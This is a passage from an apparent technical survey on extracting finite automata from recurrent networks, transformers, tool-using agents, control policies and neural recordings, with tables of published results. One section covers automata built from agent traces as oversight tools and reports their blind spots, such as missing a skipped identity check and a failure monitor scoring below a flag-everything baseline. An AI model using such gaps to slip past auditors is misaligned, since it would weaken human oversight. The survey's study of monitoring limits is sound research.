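The last step cannot undo the third, because removing members from a group leaves the others matching. A solution always exists, since in the worst case every prefix gets its own group. Each group becomes a state whose prediction is the average of its members' predictions, weighted by how likely each prefix is. For example, if the prefixes that give the symbol *a* probabilities of 0.50 and 0.58 occur with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, their joint state gives *a* a probability of 0.52.

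The learner can stop at any time, and the PDFA's next-symbol probabilities will still be within t of the network's after every prefix in the table. For other strings, the only evidence is a comparison on random samples. The guarantee also applies only to individual predictions, so errors can compound over a string. If the network gives each symbol of a string a probability of 0.5 and the PDFA gives it 0.6, they differ by only 0.1 at each step, but after ten symbols the PDFA's probability for the string is about six times the network's. With a tolerance of 0.1, the learner also treats a symbol that the network never produces like one that it produces 9 per cent of the time, a difference that may matter a great deal to an auditor.

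### How well the PDFAs matched trained networks

Weiss and colleagues tested the method on LSTMs trained on ten data sets from SPiCe, a sequence prediction competition, and on several small PDFAs. They compared the results with those from weighted automata and n-grams, which predict from counts of the last few symbols. The table gives the percentage of steps at which the extracted model and the network disagreed about the most likely next symbol, with the number of states in brackets.

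| Training data | PDFA | Weighted automaton | n-gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPiCe 0 | 8.4 (4,988) | 5.3 (150) | 9.6 |
| SPiCe 1 | 9.3 (152) | 31.9 (12) | 33.7 |
| SPiCe 2 | 8.0 (962) | 26.3 (7) | 27.8 |
| SPiCe 4 | 30.1 (4,999) | 45.3 (450) | 9.9 |
| SPiCe 6 | 59.3 (5,000) | 70.5 (17) | 28.5 |
| SPiCe 14 | 44.2 (4,999) | 53.1 (100) | 7.9 |
| Cycle of nine states | 0.0 (9) | 0.0 (80) | 12.9 |
| Parity of zeros and of ones | 0.0 (4) | 0.0 (44) | 18.9 |

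When a network had learned a small PDFA, the method recovered its exact states and transitions. It did so for probabilistic versions of all seven Tomita languages and for three languages that no n-gram can capture, because the next symbol can depend on symbols arbitrarily far back. It also did best on three of the small synthetic SPiCe sets. But on six of the ten SPiCe sets, n-grams matched the network much better, with tables of up to 187,000 entries.

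The state counts suggest why. Weiss and colleagues limited the observation table to 5,000 prefixes, and on seven of the ten sets the PDFA had between 4,987 and 5,000 states, so the tolerance had merged almost no prefixes. Such an automaton is a tree of common prefixes, with guessed transitions wherever the tree ends. A larger tolerance would merge more prefixes, but it can merge too many. On SPiCe 1, a tolerance of 0.1 produced a PDFA with a single state, which disagreed with the network at 37.6 per cent of steps. The result in the table comes from a tolerance of 0.05.

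### Fixed classes instead of a tolerance

The groups become unique if the learner compares predictions by a transitive rule. *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine, 2024) analyzes several such rules. Quantization divides the range from 0 to 1 into κ equal intervals and treats two predictions as equal if every symbol's probability falls into the same interval in both. Other rules require the two predictions to have the same r most likely symbols, or to give nonzero probability to the same symbols. This last rule separates forbidden symbols from rare ones, and a learner can combine it with quantization.

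Two prefixes belong to the same state if their predictions are equal in this sense after every continuation. This relation, which Carrasco and colleagues call a congruence, extends the Nerode criterion to probabilities. If the relation has finitely many classes, their version of L* stops and returns a PDFA with the fewest possible states. This theorem assumes correct answers to equivalence queries, but in practice those answers come from sampling.

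Quantization resolves the case of 0.50, 0.58 and 0.66, but it produces an extra state. With κ = 10, the first two probabilities of a fall into the same interval, but the corresponding probabilities of b (0.50, 0.42 and 0.34) fall into three different intervals. All three prefixes therefore become separate states, whereas a tolerance of 0.1 would have needed only two. Quantization also separates 0.599 from 0.601 while grouping 0.501 with 0.599. Weiss and colleagues had considered quantization for this purpose and thought it might be too aggressive at the edges of the intervals.

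Carrasco and colleagues show that a tolerance can cause worse problems than an arbitrary choice. In one example, a PDFA has three states whose predictions for a symbol are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and the tolerance is 0.15. There are three ways to group these predictions so that those in the same group differ by no more than the tolerance. Two of these groupings lead to a three-state automaton and the other to a two-state one.

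In another example, a language model generates a string of a's. The probability of continuing is 0.4 when the string has length 1, 2, 4, 7, 11 and so on, with gaps that keep growing, and 0.6 at all other lengths. A one-state PDFA that always continues with probability 0.5 is never off by more than 0.1, which is within the tolerance of 0.15. But a learner that requires matching futures within each state would need infinitely many states. No two of the lengths with probability 0.4 have matching futures, because the gap to the next such length is different each time.

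Quantization with κ = 3 makes the number of classes finite in this example, since 0.4 and 0.6 both lie between one third and two thirds. With κ = 2, a boundary at 0.5 separates them, and the number of classes is infinite again. Fewer intervals don't guarantee fewer states, because the number of states also depends on where the boundaries fall.

The same dependence can be useful. The two-state system that an observer misreads 10 per cent of the time needs infinitely many PDFA states if predictions must match exactly. With κ = 2, two states are enough after the first reading, because another A is more likely than a B exactly when the latest reading was an A. Robust causal states gave the same structure. However, when a single A follows a long run of B's, the probability of another A is only about 0.519, so a prediction error of 0.02 can put this history in the wrong class.

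### Weighted automata and the Hankel matrix

A weighted automaton can describe the misread system exactly with two states and no tolerance. It gives a string w = w₁…wₙ the value

f(w) = α · A(w₁) · … · A(wₙ) · β

where α and β are fixed vectors and A(s) is the matrix for symbol s. To find the number of states it needs, an observer arranges the values of f in a Hankel matrix, which has a row for every prefix u, a column for every suffix v, and f(uv) as the entry. L* uses the same layout, but it requires a new state for every distinct row. A weighted automaton needs a new state only if a row is not a weighted sum of the rows it already has.

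The rank of the matrix is the number of rows needed to build all the others. *Links Between Multiplicity Automata, Observable Operator Models and Predictive State Representations* (Thon and Jaeger, 2015) proves that a weighted automaton for f exists if and only if this rank is finite, and that the smallest one has as many states as the rank.

Here is a corner of the matrix for the misread system, where f(w) is the probability that the readings begin with w:

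| Prefix | Followed by nothing | Followed by A | Followed by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A | 0.5 | 0.378 | 0.122 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.122 | 0.378 |
| AA | 0.378 | 0.3042 | 0.0738 |
| AB | 0.122 | 0.0482 | 0.0738 |

The first row is the sum of the rows for A and B. The row for AB is 0.072 times the row for A plus 0.172 times the row for B. The row for AA is 0.828 times the row for A minus 0.072 times the row for B. All further rows are also linear combinations of the rows for A and B, so the rank is 2.

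Hidden Markov models always behave like this. Once the hidden state is known, earlier readings have no further effect on later ones, so

f(uv) = Σ_i P(readings u, then hidden state i) · P(readings v from state i)

With N hidden states, the matrix is a sum of N terms, each of rank 1, so its rank is at most N, however many belief states there are. The weighted automaton still passes through infinitely many vectors as it reads, but it calculates each one from the last, whereas a PDFA must list them all.

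A state in a DFA or PDFA is a situation the machine can be in, whereas a state in a weighted automaton is one coordinate of a vector, and the machine is usually in a mixture of all its states. A weighted automaton with 50 states therefore resembles a recurrent network with 50 units and a linear update. It is easier to analyze than the network it was extracted from, but it doesn't give an auditor a finite list of situations to inspect.

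### Negative weights

The minus sign in the row for AA has a simple cause. Two readings of A are stronger evidence for the hidden state A than one, so the row for AA lies beyond the row for A, on the side away from B. No average of the two rows reaches that far. If the learner uses these rows as its two states, the negative number becomes a weight in the automaton. The hidden Markov model itself gives another automaton for the same readings:

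| Transition when reading A | States taken from the Hankel rows | States taken from the hidden model |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 to state 1 | 0.828 | 0.81 |
| State 1 to state 2 | −0.072 | 0.01 |
| State 2 to state 1 | 0.172 | 0.09 |
| State 2 to state 2 | 0.072 | 0.09 |

The right-hand column is easy to interpret. For example, 0.81 is the probability of staying in A (0.9) times the probability of reading A correctly (0.9). In the left-hand column, −0.072 can't be a probability. But both automata give the same value to every string, and a change of coordinates turns one into the other. A learner given only these values has no basis for choosing the interpretable version. Sometimes no interpretable version exists. Thon and Jaeger mention a process called the probability clock, which a small weighted automaton can generate but no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can.

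Negative weights can also make the learned automaton invalid as a probability model, because slightly wrong weights may give some string a negative probability. Thon and Jaeger point out that no algorithm can decide in general whether a weighted automaton defines a probability distribution. For this reason, Weiss and colleagues compared their models by how they ranked symbols instead of using measures that need valid probabilities.

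Researchers accept these drawbacks because nonnegative weights are hard to learn. Even when the structure of a probabilistic automaton is known, finding the weights that best explain a sample is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in all cases. Practitioners usually use methods that may stop at a poor solution. Learning a weighted automaton takes only linear algebra, which can also reduce the automaton to its smallest form and decide whether two automata agree on every string, both in polynomial time.

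### Removing noise by truncation

Small errors in the entries of a measured Hankel matrix destroy the exact linear dependencies between its rows, so the matrix nearly always has full rank. Spectral extraction therefore uses singular value decomposition, which writes the matrix as a sum of rank-1 matrices, each with a size called its singular value. The method keeps only the rank-1 matrices with the largest singular values and calculates the automaton's weights from them.

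The first three rows of the misread system's table form a matrix with singular values 1.5, 0.256 and 0. If the entry for AA is 0.388 instead of 0.378, the third value rises to about 0.003, and the system appears to need three states. Discarding singular values below any threshold between 0.003 and 0.256 restores the correct rank of 2. Unlike a majority vote, thresholding works without repeating any query, because it uses the relations between different entries. It can also reduce persistent errors, provided they are small and don't form a pattern that looks like an extra state.

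Truncation cannot separate a small error from a weak but real effect. If the observer misread the state 45 per cent of the time instead of 10 per cent, the readings would still depend on two hidden states, but the second singular value would be only 0.004. A threshold high enough to remove the error of 0.003 safely would probably remove the hidden states as well, and the observer would then conclude that each reading is an independent coin toss.

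Weiss and colleagues tested a spectral method by Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian, which queries the network for the matrix entries and needs no equivalence queries. It did better than the PDFA on two of the ten SPiCe sets and worse on eight. They also tested it on a network that had learned the parities of zeros and ones. A weighted automaton needs at most four states to represent such a network if the network is perfect, but the automaton that best matched its most likely symbols had 44. Smaller automata may have done almost as well, since Weiss and colleagues tried many sizes and kept the best score for each measure. Still, the example shows that a good score doesn't identify the right number of states.

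### Extraction with queries and regression

*Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (Okudono, Waga and colleagues, 2019) combined truncation with equivalence queries. The learner fills a table as L* does, and the table counts as closed when every extended row is approximately a weighted sum of existing rows. If two or more searches return the same counterexample, the learner has been discarding it as noise, so the learner lowers the threshold for singular values.

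To find counterexamples, Okudono and colleagues fit a regression that predicts the weighted automaton's vector from the network's state vector, and use it to decide which strings to try next. The search favors strings that lead to regions it has not yet explored. It returns a string as a counterexample if the automaton's output differs from the network's by at least 0.05.

"Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces" reports an experiment on random weighted automata with 10 to 20 states and 4 to 15 symbols. An LSTM was trained on 9,000 strings from each automaton, and a new automaton was then extracted from each LSTM. When the training strings were drawn uniformly, the mean squared error between the extracted automaton and the LSTM on new strings averaged 0.00044 with the better of two settings, a typical difference of about 0.02 on a scale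 from 0 to 1. A plain breadth-first search for counterexamples reached 0.00042 in about the same time, so the regression-based search gave no advantage on uniformly drawn strings.

The advantage appeared when the training strings followed a rule that a symbol could not return once another had replaced it, so aabccc was allowed but aaba was not. The setting with the least thorough search then gave the smallest errors. Okudono and colleagues suggest that a wider search finds counterexamples among the forbidden strings, where the network behaves erratically, and that learning from them makes the automaton less accurate on ordinary strings. They measured errors only on allowed strings. An auditor who wants to know how the network reacts to unusual input would need the counterexamples that this setting avoids.

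The extracted automata generally had a few times as many states as the originals. For the largest task, where the originals had 20 states and 15 symbols, the extracted automata averaged 38 states. Extracted automata ran about 1,300 times faster than the networks. But the networks had learned from weighted automata, so the tests favored the method.

In a harder test, a network learned to score strings of parentheses and digits. The correct score was 0 for unbalanced strings and 1 − (1/2)^N for balanced ones nested N deep. No weighted automaton can compute this score for every depth. The automaton extracted with a moderate search recognized balanced strings of depth 1, and the one extracted with a more thorough search reached depth 2. After Okudono and colleagues removed weights close to zero, the diagrams could be read as ordinary automata. An automaton with negative weights can therefore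 still be readable, but the reader may have to simplify it first, and the simplified version has to be checked against the network again.

### What each model class assumes

Each of these models avoids one requirement of a DFA by imposing another:

| Model | Assumption it drops | Assumption it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic machine | Each region and symbol lead to one next region | The current region contains everything in the past that affects the next transition |
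| PDFA with a tolerance | Outputs are yes or no, and equal states behave identically | Finitely many groups of prefixes match pairwise and have consistent transitions |
| PDFA with fixed classes | Closeness alone decides which predictions are equal | The chosen boundaries produce finitely many classes |
| Weighted automaton | The machine is in one of finitely many states | All rows of the Hankel matrix are weighted sums of finitely many, and errors are smaller than the effects of interest |

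A trained network is not guaranteed to satisfy any of the added assumptions. An observer can test the first by predicting several steps ahead. For the two kinds of PDFA, a number of states that keeps rising with the size of the table suggests that the classes are not finite at the chosen precision. For a weighted automaton, the warning sign is that the singular values decline smoothly, with no gap in which to place the threshold.

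Large vocabularies also make extraction harder in practice, because a PDFA needs a transition for every state and symbol. With 50,000 tokens, an automaton of 100 states has five million transitions to check. Carrasco and colleagues report that researchers have analyzed constrained language models using combined rules, such as quantization and the set of possible symbols. Weiss and colleagues note that their algorithm can query a transformer as easily as a recurrent network, but that the analogy between the network and a PDFA then no longer holds. The extracted states would still summarize the transformer's predictions, but they might not correspond to anything it carries from one token to the next.

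## Transformers, control policies and biological networks as test cases

A transformer carries forward a record of everything it has read, which grows with every token. It therefore has no fixed-length vector that an extraction algorithm could use as the state.

The table compares four kinds of system against Jacobsson's seven requirements. An agent here is a language model that does a task by calling tools, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and reading their output. A control policy is a network that chooses the actions of a robot or a player in a game. "Laboratory only" means the requirement holds only while the observer runs the whole system and controls everything around it.

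| Requirement | Transformer | Language-model agent | Control policy and its surroundings | Biological network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete time | Met | Met | Laboratory only | Violated |
| Identifiable input, state and output | Violated | Violated | Laboratory only | Violated |
| Readable full state | Laboratory only | Laboratory only | Laboratory only | Violated |
| State that the observer can set | Laboratory only | Laboratory only | Laboratory only | Violated |
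| Deterministic update | Laboratory only | Laboratory only | Laboratory only | Violated |
| Fixed weights | Laboratory only | Laboratory only | Met | Violated |
| Discrete inputs and outputs | Met | Met | Violated | Laboratory only |

The table has no row for separable states because they depend on how each network was trained. Many of the transformer's entries are marked "laboratory only" because a customer of an online model can't read its stored numbers, and the provider can replace the weights between queries. Server load can also change the model's answers.

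### What could serve as a transformer's state

For every token it reads, a transformer stores two vectors per layer, a key and a value. At later positions, attention compares the current token with the stored keys and averages the values, giving more weight to better matches. A network with one layer and vectors of 16 numbers stores 32 numbers per token, or 3,200 after 100 tokens. If C(t) is this store, the update is

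C(t+1) = C(t) followed by the entry for x(t+1)

The update is deterministic, and anyone who runs the network can read all of C. But the store never returns to an earlier value, because it gets longer at every step. A breadth-first search over binary strings would find two new states after one symbol, four after two and 1,024 after ten, building a prefix tree without ever closing a loop. Merging nearby vectors doesn't help, since the distance between a list of 320 numbers and a list of 352 has no obvious meaning.

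Limiting a transformer's context makes the extracted machine finite, but not necessarily useful. A DFA can reproduce a transformer that reads only the last 32 binary symbols, but using one state for each possible window takes more than four billion states. Like the finite machine for the doubling map, this DFA would mostly describe a storage limit.

Position causes another difficulty. Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, point out that the network represents the same symbol by different numbers at position 5 and at position 50. They call this an inherent nondeterminism, but it arises only because the transition table leaves out position. Including position makes the table deterministic again. The automaton then needs a new set of states for every position, as in the forty-state automaton that counted symbols to reproduce a network's errors.

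Researchers have therefore looked for a shorter vector. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, use the activations that the network's last step turns into output scores. This vector fully determines the current output, but later positions in their one-layer network do not use it, because attention there works on the stored keys and values. Two strings can give the same vector but different stored keys and values, so the architecture does not guarantee that the vectors will still match after the same symbol is added to both strings.

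Adriaensen and Maene respond that the network computes the automaton's state from the whole string instead of updating it symbol by symbol. If the network recognizes the language correctly, two strings that share a state will still share one after the same symbol is added to both. The transitions therefore describe real regularities in what the network computes, but the network doesn't perform them as steps. An observer also can't put the network in a chosen state by writing the state's vector into it, so the search has to clear the context and rerun the whole string, which is slow but exact.

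Zhang and colleagues work with BERT, a transformer that reads a whole text at once, in both directions. They use the vector that BERT computes for a marker placed before the text. This vector summarizes the text for classification. Adding a symbol changes the calculation at every position, so they describe the transitions between these vectors as a simulation of state changes. The belief state, which Balcells and colleagues could decode from language models, is another candidate for the automaton's state.

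### Extraction from small transformers

Adriaensen and Maene extracted Moore machines, which are like DFAs but allow more state labels than "accept" and "reject". For each language, they trained three networks to output the target automaton's state after every symbol. The training strings had 32 symbols and the test strings had 100. They extracted the machines with the query method of Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, with a limit of 30 seconds. The percentages below are for the last ten positions of the test strings.

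| Language | Transformer correct | Extracted machine agrees with transformer | Target machine found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only ones | 100 | 100 | 3 of 3 |
| Begins with 1 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 2 of 3 |
| Walk along two squares | 100 | 100 | 3 of 3 |
| Walk along three squares | 95.0 | 95.0 | 3 of 3 |
| Brackets nested one deep | 99.6 | 99.6 | 3 of 3 |
| Brackets nested two deep | 100 | 100 | 3 of 3 |
| Parity | 45.8 | 49.6 | 2 of 3 |

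Adriaensen and Maene conclude that the method returns the correct automaton whenever the transformer has learned the language. But it sometimes did so even when the transformer had not. The parity networks made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average, and on long strings they did no better than guessing. Two of the three extractions still returned the correct two-state parity machine within a quarter of a second, presumably because the search for counterexamples had checked only strings short enough for the network to get right. In the five rows with three correct machines, the two percentages have to be equal, because a correct machine agrees with the network exactly where the network is right and so reproduces none of its errors.

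The method did better at exposing a flaw in training. Some researchers train only on strings that belong to the language. Such strings never enter a garbage state, from which no continuation leads to acceptance. Networks trained only on strings of ones had 0 per cent accuracy on the last ten positions in a test set that also contained other strings. The extracted machines matched these networks completely and lacked the garbage state.

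Sequence accuracy, a common measure, would not have revealed this fault. It counts a string as correctly rejected once the network has marked a single symbol as invalid, regardless of the network's later answers. A network without a garbage state can therefore get a perfect score.

As an intermediate step, Zhang and colleagues trained a recurrent network to reproduce the transformer's answers and summary vectors, and then extracted a DFA from that network. The table gives some of their results for BERT, as percentages, on test sets in which about half the strings belonged to the language.

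| Language | Transformer correct | Recurrent network agrees with transformer | DFA agrees with transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomita 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Tomita 3 | 92.2 | 90.0 | 97.3 |
| Tomita 5 | 53.1 | 77.9 | 75.7 |
| Tomita 6 | 50.2 | 52.9 | 76.0 |
| Binary numbers divisible by 3 | 47.8 | 65.3 | 69.1 |
| Parity | 50.1 | 49.9 | 99.6 |

In four of these rows, the DFA matches the transformer better than the network it came from does. In the strangest row, parity, the recurrent network agreed with the transformer on half the strings, so the DFA can't have reached 99.6 per cent by copying the recurrent network faithfully. If the transformer gave the same answer to nearly every string, that would explain both its accuracy and the DFA's agreement with it. The transformer would be right half the time, and a DFA with a single state would agree with it almost perfectly. High agreement on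 a balanced test set therefore needs to be compared with the agreement that the best constant answer would achieve.

Where the transformers learned badly, the extracted automata grew to about 30 states, although the languages need fewer than ten. Zhang and colleagues read this as evidence that the transformers had memorized sequences instead of learning the rule. Adriaensen and Maene object that the regions used to build such an automaton belong to the recurrent network, so the automaton is not aligned with the transformer. Some of the extra states may come from errors in the recurrent network's imitation of the transformer, since L* adds states for irregular answers whatever their source.

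### How transformers keep track of a state

Research on state tracking explains why no layer of a transformer works like a recurrent state vector. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to track the order of a set of objects through a series of rearrangements. Each ordering is a state, so a DFA needs six states for three objects and 120 for five. The models, mostly with 160 million weights, processed sequences of 100 rearrangements and had to output the ordering after each one.

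Li and colleagues compared several possible algorithms. A step-by-step algorithm applies each rearrangement to the previous ordering, as a DFA does. An associative scan combines neighboring rearrangements in pairs, then combines the pairs into fours, and so on. After l layers, each position holds the combined effect of the last 2^l rearrangements, so seven layers are enough for 100. Li and colleagues trained linear maps to read the ordering from each layer and found that their accuracy rose roughly exponentially with depth, as expected from a scan. They also copied activations for the beginning of a sequence from one run into another to find the layers at which these still affected the answer. The results again fitted a scan, and the researchers found no evidence of step-by-step updating. They caution that such patterns are necessary for a given algorithm but don't prove that the network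 uses it.

In a scan, the middle layers hold the effect of a stretch of input rather than the current state. Suppose a transformer computes parity this way, and an observer reads a layer that has combined only the last two symbols. The strings 100 and 000 both end in 00, so this layer holds "even" for both, although 100 contains an odd number of ones. A region built from these vectors would include strings of both parities, and splitting it couldn't separate them because the vectors contain no information about the first symbol. This would look like noise or a hidden variable, but the observer would only have to read a deeper layer to resolve it.

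Some of the models used a variant of the scan. Every rearrangement is either even or odd, depending on how many two-object swaps it takes. These models first computed whether the overall rearrangement was even or odd, then filled in the rest of the ordering. For some kinds of model, the order of the training data was enough to determine which mechanism appeared.

Both mechanisms were accurate up to about the training length and then failed abruptly. In the second kind of model, the even-or-odd part stayed correct on longer inputs than the full ordering did. For three objects, a six-state DFA therefore describes such a model only up to a certain length. Beyond that length, only a two-state DFA for the even-or-odd part is still accurate, until it fails too.

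There is also a theoretical reason to expect a limit. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) explains that published analyses place transformers of fixed depth and limited numerical precision among circuits whose depth doesn't grow with the input. If a standard conjecture holds, such circuits can't track five objects through arbitrarily long series of rearrangements, so the 120-state DFA can match any given transformer of this kind only up to some length.

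The limit disappears if the model may write out intermediate steps, as long as their number can grow in proportion to the input. A transformer can then recognize every regular language, because it can write down the current state and read it again. This puts part of the state in the text, where an observer can see it. In practice, when ten models were tested on five documents describing 1,000 events in which items swapped rooms, three solved all five by written reasoning and five solved at most one. Five documents are too few to rank the models precisely, but enough to show that the ability varies widely.

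In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) turned the rearrangement task into code that occasionally prints variable values. Transformers still failed, while recurrent networks with a linear update did well. Siems and colleagues argue that code is often hard to track because the reader can't see every action. They model such code as an automaton with random transitions that occasionally reveals its exact state. For an observer extracting a DFA, the unseen actions are hidden inputs, which can greatly increase the number of states.

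*Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the match between transformers and automata as functional, not structural. Inputs that need the same continuation may share a representation, but that representation is continuous and spread over many activations. On this view, an extracted DFA can predict what a transformer will do even if the DFA's states are not parts of the transformer.

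### Agents with tools and memory

An agent's next action depends on the language model and its context, but also on files, databases, websites and notes saved during earlier tasks, which other people may change while the agent works. If an agent books the last seat on a flight and an observer then gives the model the same text again, the booking system will report that the flight is full. L* would record two different answers to the same query. L* assumes that the system is reset before every query. An observer can do this inside a sandbox by restoring a copy of the whole virtual machine, but L* has no reset outside one.

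A state machine can be learned without resets under strict conditions. *Learning EFSM Models with Registers in Guards* (Vega, Groz and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that learns from one continuous run. It uses a homing sequence, a fixed series of inputs whose outputs identify the state the machine ends in. For the parity machine, a single 0 is a homing sequence, because the output after it shows whether the machine is in Even or Odd. Whenever the current state is uncertain, the algorithm sends the homing sequence and then follows known transitions to the state to be explored.

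The main example is a vending machine with two control states and internal variables for the chosen drink and the money paid. The homing sequence inserts a coin of 100, presses the serve button and selects coffee. The learner recovered the exact model after 39 inputs. A second machine, with four states, took 372 inputs, partly because the learner was set to allow for an internal variable that turned out not to matter. The learner first built 11 states and merged them later.

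The method assumes that the machine is deterministic, that it can get from any state to any other, and that no hidden value affects it. An agent that deletes a file or sends an email may never return to its earlier situation, and another user's changes are hidden values. The method could therefore work for an agent in a closed simulation, but it gives no guarantee for one on the open internet.

Observers can avoid the reset problem by learning from recordings. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, built automata from twelve public collections of agent runs. They reduced each message to an activity, usually the name of the tool in use, and merged all points in the recordings that followed the same activity. In the sequence user, search, edit, search, execute, both searches become one state, with one arrow to "edit" and another to "execute".

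The resulting automaton is deterministic by construction. Each state stands for the latest activity, so the label of the next activity fixes the next state, and transitions can't conflict. This doesn't show whether the agent's choice between "edit" and "execute" is determined. The number of states is also fixed in advance, at one per activity plus a start state, so the twelve automata had 7 to 43 states for recordings with 6 to 42 activities.

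Cho and colleagues measured how much of each new recording the automaton could follow, and the share was at least 99.7 per cent. The automata also rejected at least 99.9 per cent of recordings whose steps had been shuffled, so they did not simply accept everything. They were worse at detecting a missing step, and on customer-service runs for a telephone company, the automaton accepted 39 per cent of recordings with one step removed. This is a serious weakness for an auditor who needs to know whether an agent skipped an identity check.

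Their prediction results show whether the automaton's state leaves out relevant history. For SWE-agent, a program that repairs software, the average uncertainty about the next activity was 1.07 bits when the predictor knew only the automaton's state, and 0.69 bits when it also used a longer history. The latest activity therefore leaves out part of what determines the agent's next step. For a collection of safety tests, history reduced the uncertainty only from 1.24 to 1.16 bits, so the remaining uncertainty came from either randomness or information absent from the list of activities.

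In the customer-service tests, an automaton built from the runs of four language models could follow all four perfectly. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that the tools and tasks shape the automaton more than the choice of model does. Perfect replay is weak evidence for that, since an automaton built from pooled recordings contains nearly all of their transitions anyway. The automata built for each model separately are stronger evidence, because they shared most of their transitions, weighted toward the same dominant paths. If Cho and colleagues are right, readers can learn little from such an automaton about how one model differs from another.

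The automata still helped to predict failure. Features based on them, together with details such as message length and error rate, ranked a failing run above a successful one up to 94 per cent of the time. A simpler monitor meant to stop SWE-agent early scored 0.904 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed failures and false alarms. But 84 per cent of the runs failed, so a monitor that flagged every run would have scored 0.914. Several of the researchers work at Holistic AI, which sells tools for overseeing AI systems and provided the computing resources.

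### Control policies and continuous inputs

A recurrent control policy has a fixed-size state vector, but its inputs are often camera images or sensor readings, which the observer also has to divide into regions. Jacobsson warned that any finite division can make a deterministic system look nondeterministic, because two inputs assigned the same symbol may lead to different states.

Suppose a policy brakes when the distance to an obstacle, in meters, is less than twice the speed in meters per second. The observer records distances in steps of 5 meters. At 11 meters per second, the policy brakes below 22 meters, so within the step from 20 to 25 meters it brakes at 21 but not at 24. If all distances in this step are equally common, the table gives a braking probability of 0.4, although the policy is deterministic.

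Dividing the step at 22 meters removes the conflict for this speed. But at a speed of 11.5, the policy brakes below 23 meters, so the conflict returns. Since speed varies continuously, no finite set of distance symbols works for every speed. Halving the steps halves the share of readings that cause a conflict, so the table improves but never becomes exact. Jacobsson suggested that CrySSMEx could try splitting the input region first, and split the state only if that did not make the outcome more predictable. For truly continuous inputs, he expected to need the same search he had proposed for noise, which can undo splits.

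Koul, Greydanus and Fern (2019), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, made the policy itself discrete. They trained two small networks, one for observations and one for the memory vector, to compress their inputs into codes with entries of −1, 0 or 1 and reconstruct the inputs from those codes. They then inserted both networks into the policy and trained it further to preserve its behavior. A code with k entries has at most 3^k possible values, so the policy has finitely many observation symbols and memory states. They ran the policy, recorded the codes to build a Moore machine, and minimized it.

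They tested the method on artificial tasks and six Atari games. For a policy that played Pong perfectly, the smallest machine had three memory states and ten observation symbols. The observation alone determined the next state, so the policy was reacting to the screen without using its memory. Nobody could have read this from the original weights.

The machine describes the policy after the extra training, which may play differently from the original policy even if the two score equally. A machine built from recorded play also has no entry for an observation that never occurred in a given state, and such an observation may come up in an unusual game.

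In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021) argue that minimization, the last step, can merge states that mean different things. In the parity network, for example, it merges (0, 1) with (1, 0). This doesn't affect the predicted outputs, but it hides a distinction the network makes. They therefore start from the full machine and simplify it only in ways that preserve the policy's decision points. They report that this gave new insights in seven Atari games and three control tasks.

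A policy's memory may also lie outside the network. Jacobsson describes experiments by Ziemke and Thieme in which some evolved robot controllers used their surroundings as memory. For example, a robot could remember which way to turn by driving along the left or right wall. The network's state vector might then be the same in both cases, so an automaton extracted from the network alone would miss what the robot remembers. In a simulator, the observer can include the robot's position in the state, but must measure a physical robot's position, which adds observation noise. Jacobsson also mentions earlier work by Fox, Ghallab, Infantes and Long, who modeled robot behavior with hidden Markov models but needed some human interpretation of the observations.

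### Recordings from living brains

A brain doesn't move in steps, so the observer has to choose a time interval, and the transition table depends on this choice. Suppose a group of neurons switches between two states at random, at an average rate of r switches per second in each direction. The probability of finding it in the other state after Δ seconds is

P = (1 − e^(−2rΔ)) / 2

With two switches per second, P is about 0.02 for an interval of 10 milliseconds and 0.43 for half a second. The table for 10 milliseconds describes two stable states, while the table for half a second describes nearly a coin toss. Tiňo's objection to Kolen's wheel, that a recurrent network has no sampling rate to choose, doesn't apply here. Jacobsson thought that differential equations could replace the transition function, but that developing this idea would rely heavily on control theory.

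Short intervals are also a problem because they contain few spikes, the brief electrical pulses neurons use to communicate. A neuron that fires at random moments, averaging 20 spikes per second, produces at least one spike in 18 per cent of 10-millisecond intervals. At 40 spikes per second, it does so in 33 per cent. A single short interval therefore barely distinguishes the two rates, while a long one may contain a switch between them. Recordings also cover only a small fraction of the neurons that influence one another, so most of the state remains hidden.

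Researchers usually respond by fitting a model with a few hidden states and random transitions, then comparing it with other models to judge whether the states exist. Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015) did this in *Single-Trial Spike Trains in Parietal Cortex Reveal Discrete Steps During Decision-Making*. While a monkey decides which way a pattern is moving, the average firing rate of certain neurons rises or falls gradually. Sudden jumps at different times in different trials can produce this ramp, which many researchers had taken as a sign that the brain accumulates evidence. For example, if a neuron jumps from 10 to 30 spikes per second in each trial, and the jump times are spread evenly over one second, then half the trials have jumped after half a second and the average is 20.

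Latimer and colleagues fitted two kinds of model to the individual trials, one with sudden steps and one with a gradual ramp. The step model fitted better for about three-quarters of the neurons that distinguished between the choices.

Four years later, Zoltowski, Latimer and colleagues (2019) revisited the comparison in *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons during Decision-Making*. They gave the ramp model a baseline firing rate above zero and a more flexible relation between the hidden variable and the firing rate. The improved model accounted for roughly as many neurons as the step model did, so the earlier preference for discrete states had depended partly on the limits of the original ramp model. For many neurons, the improved ramp also fluctuated so strongly that it looked much like a series of steps.

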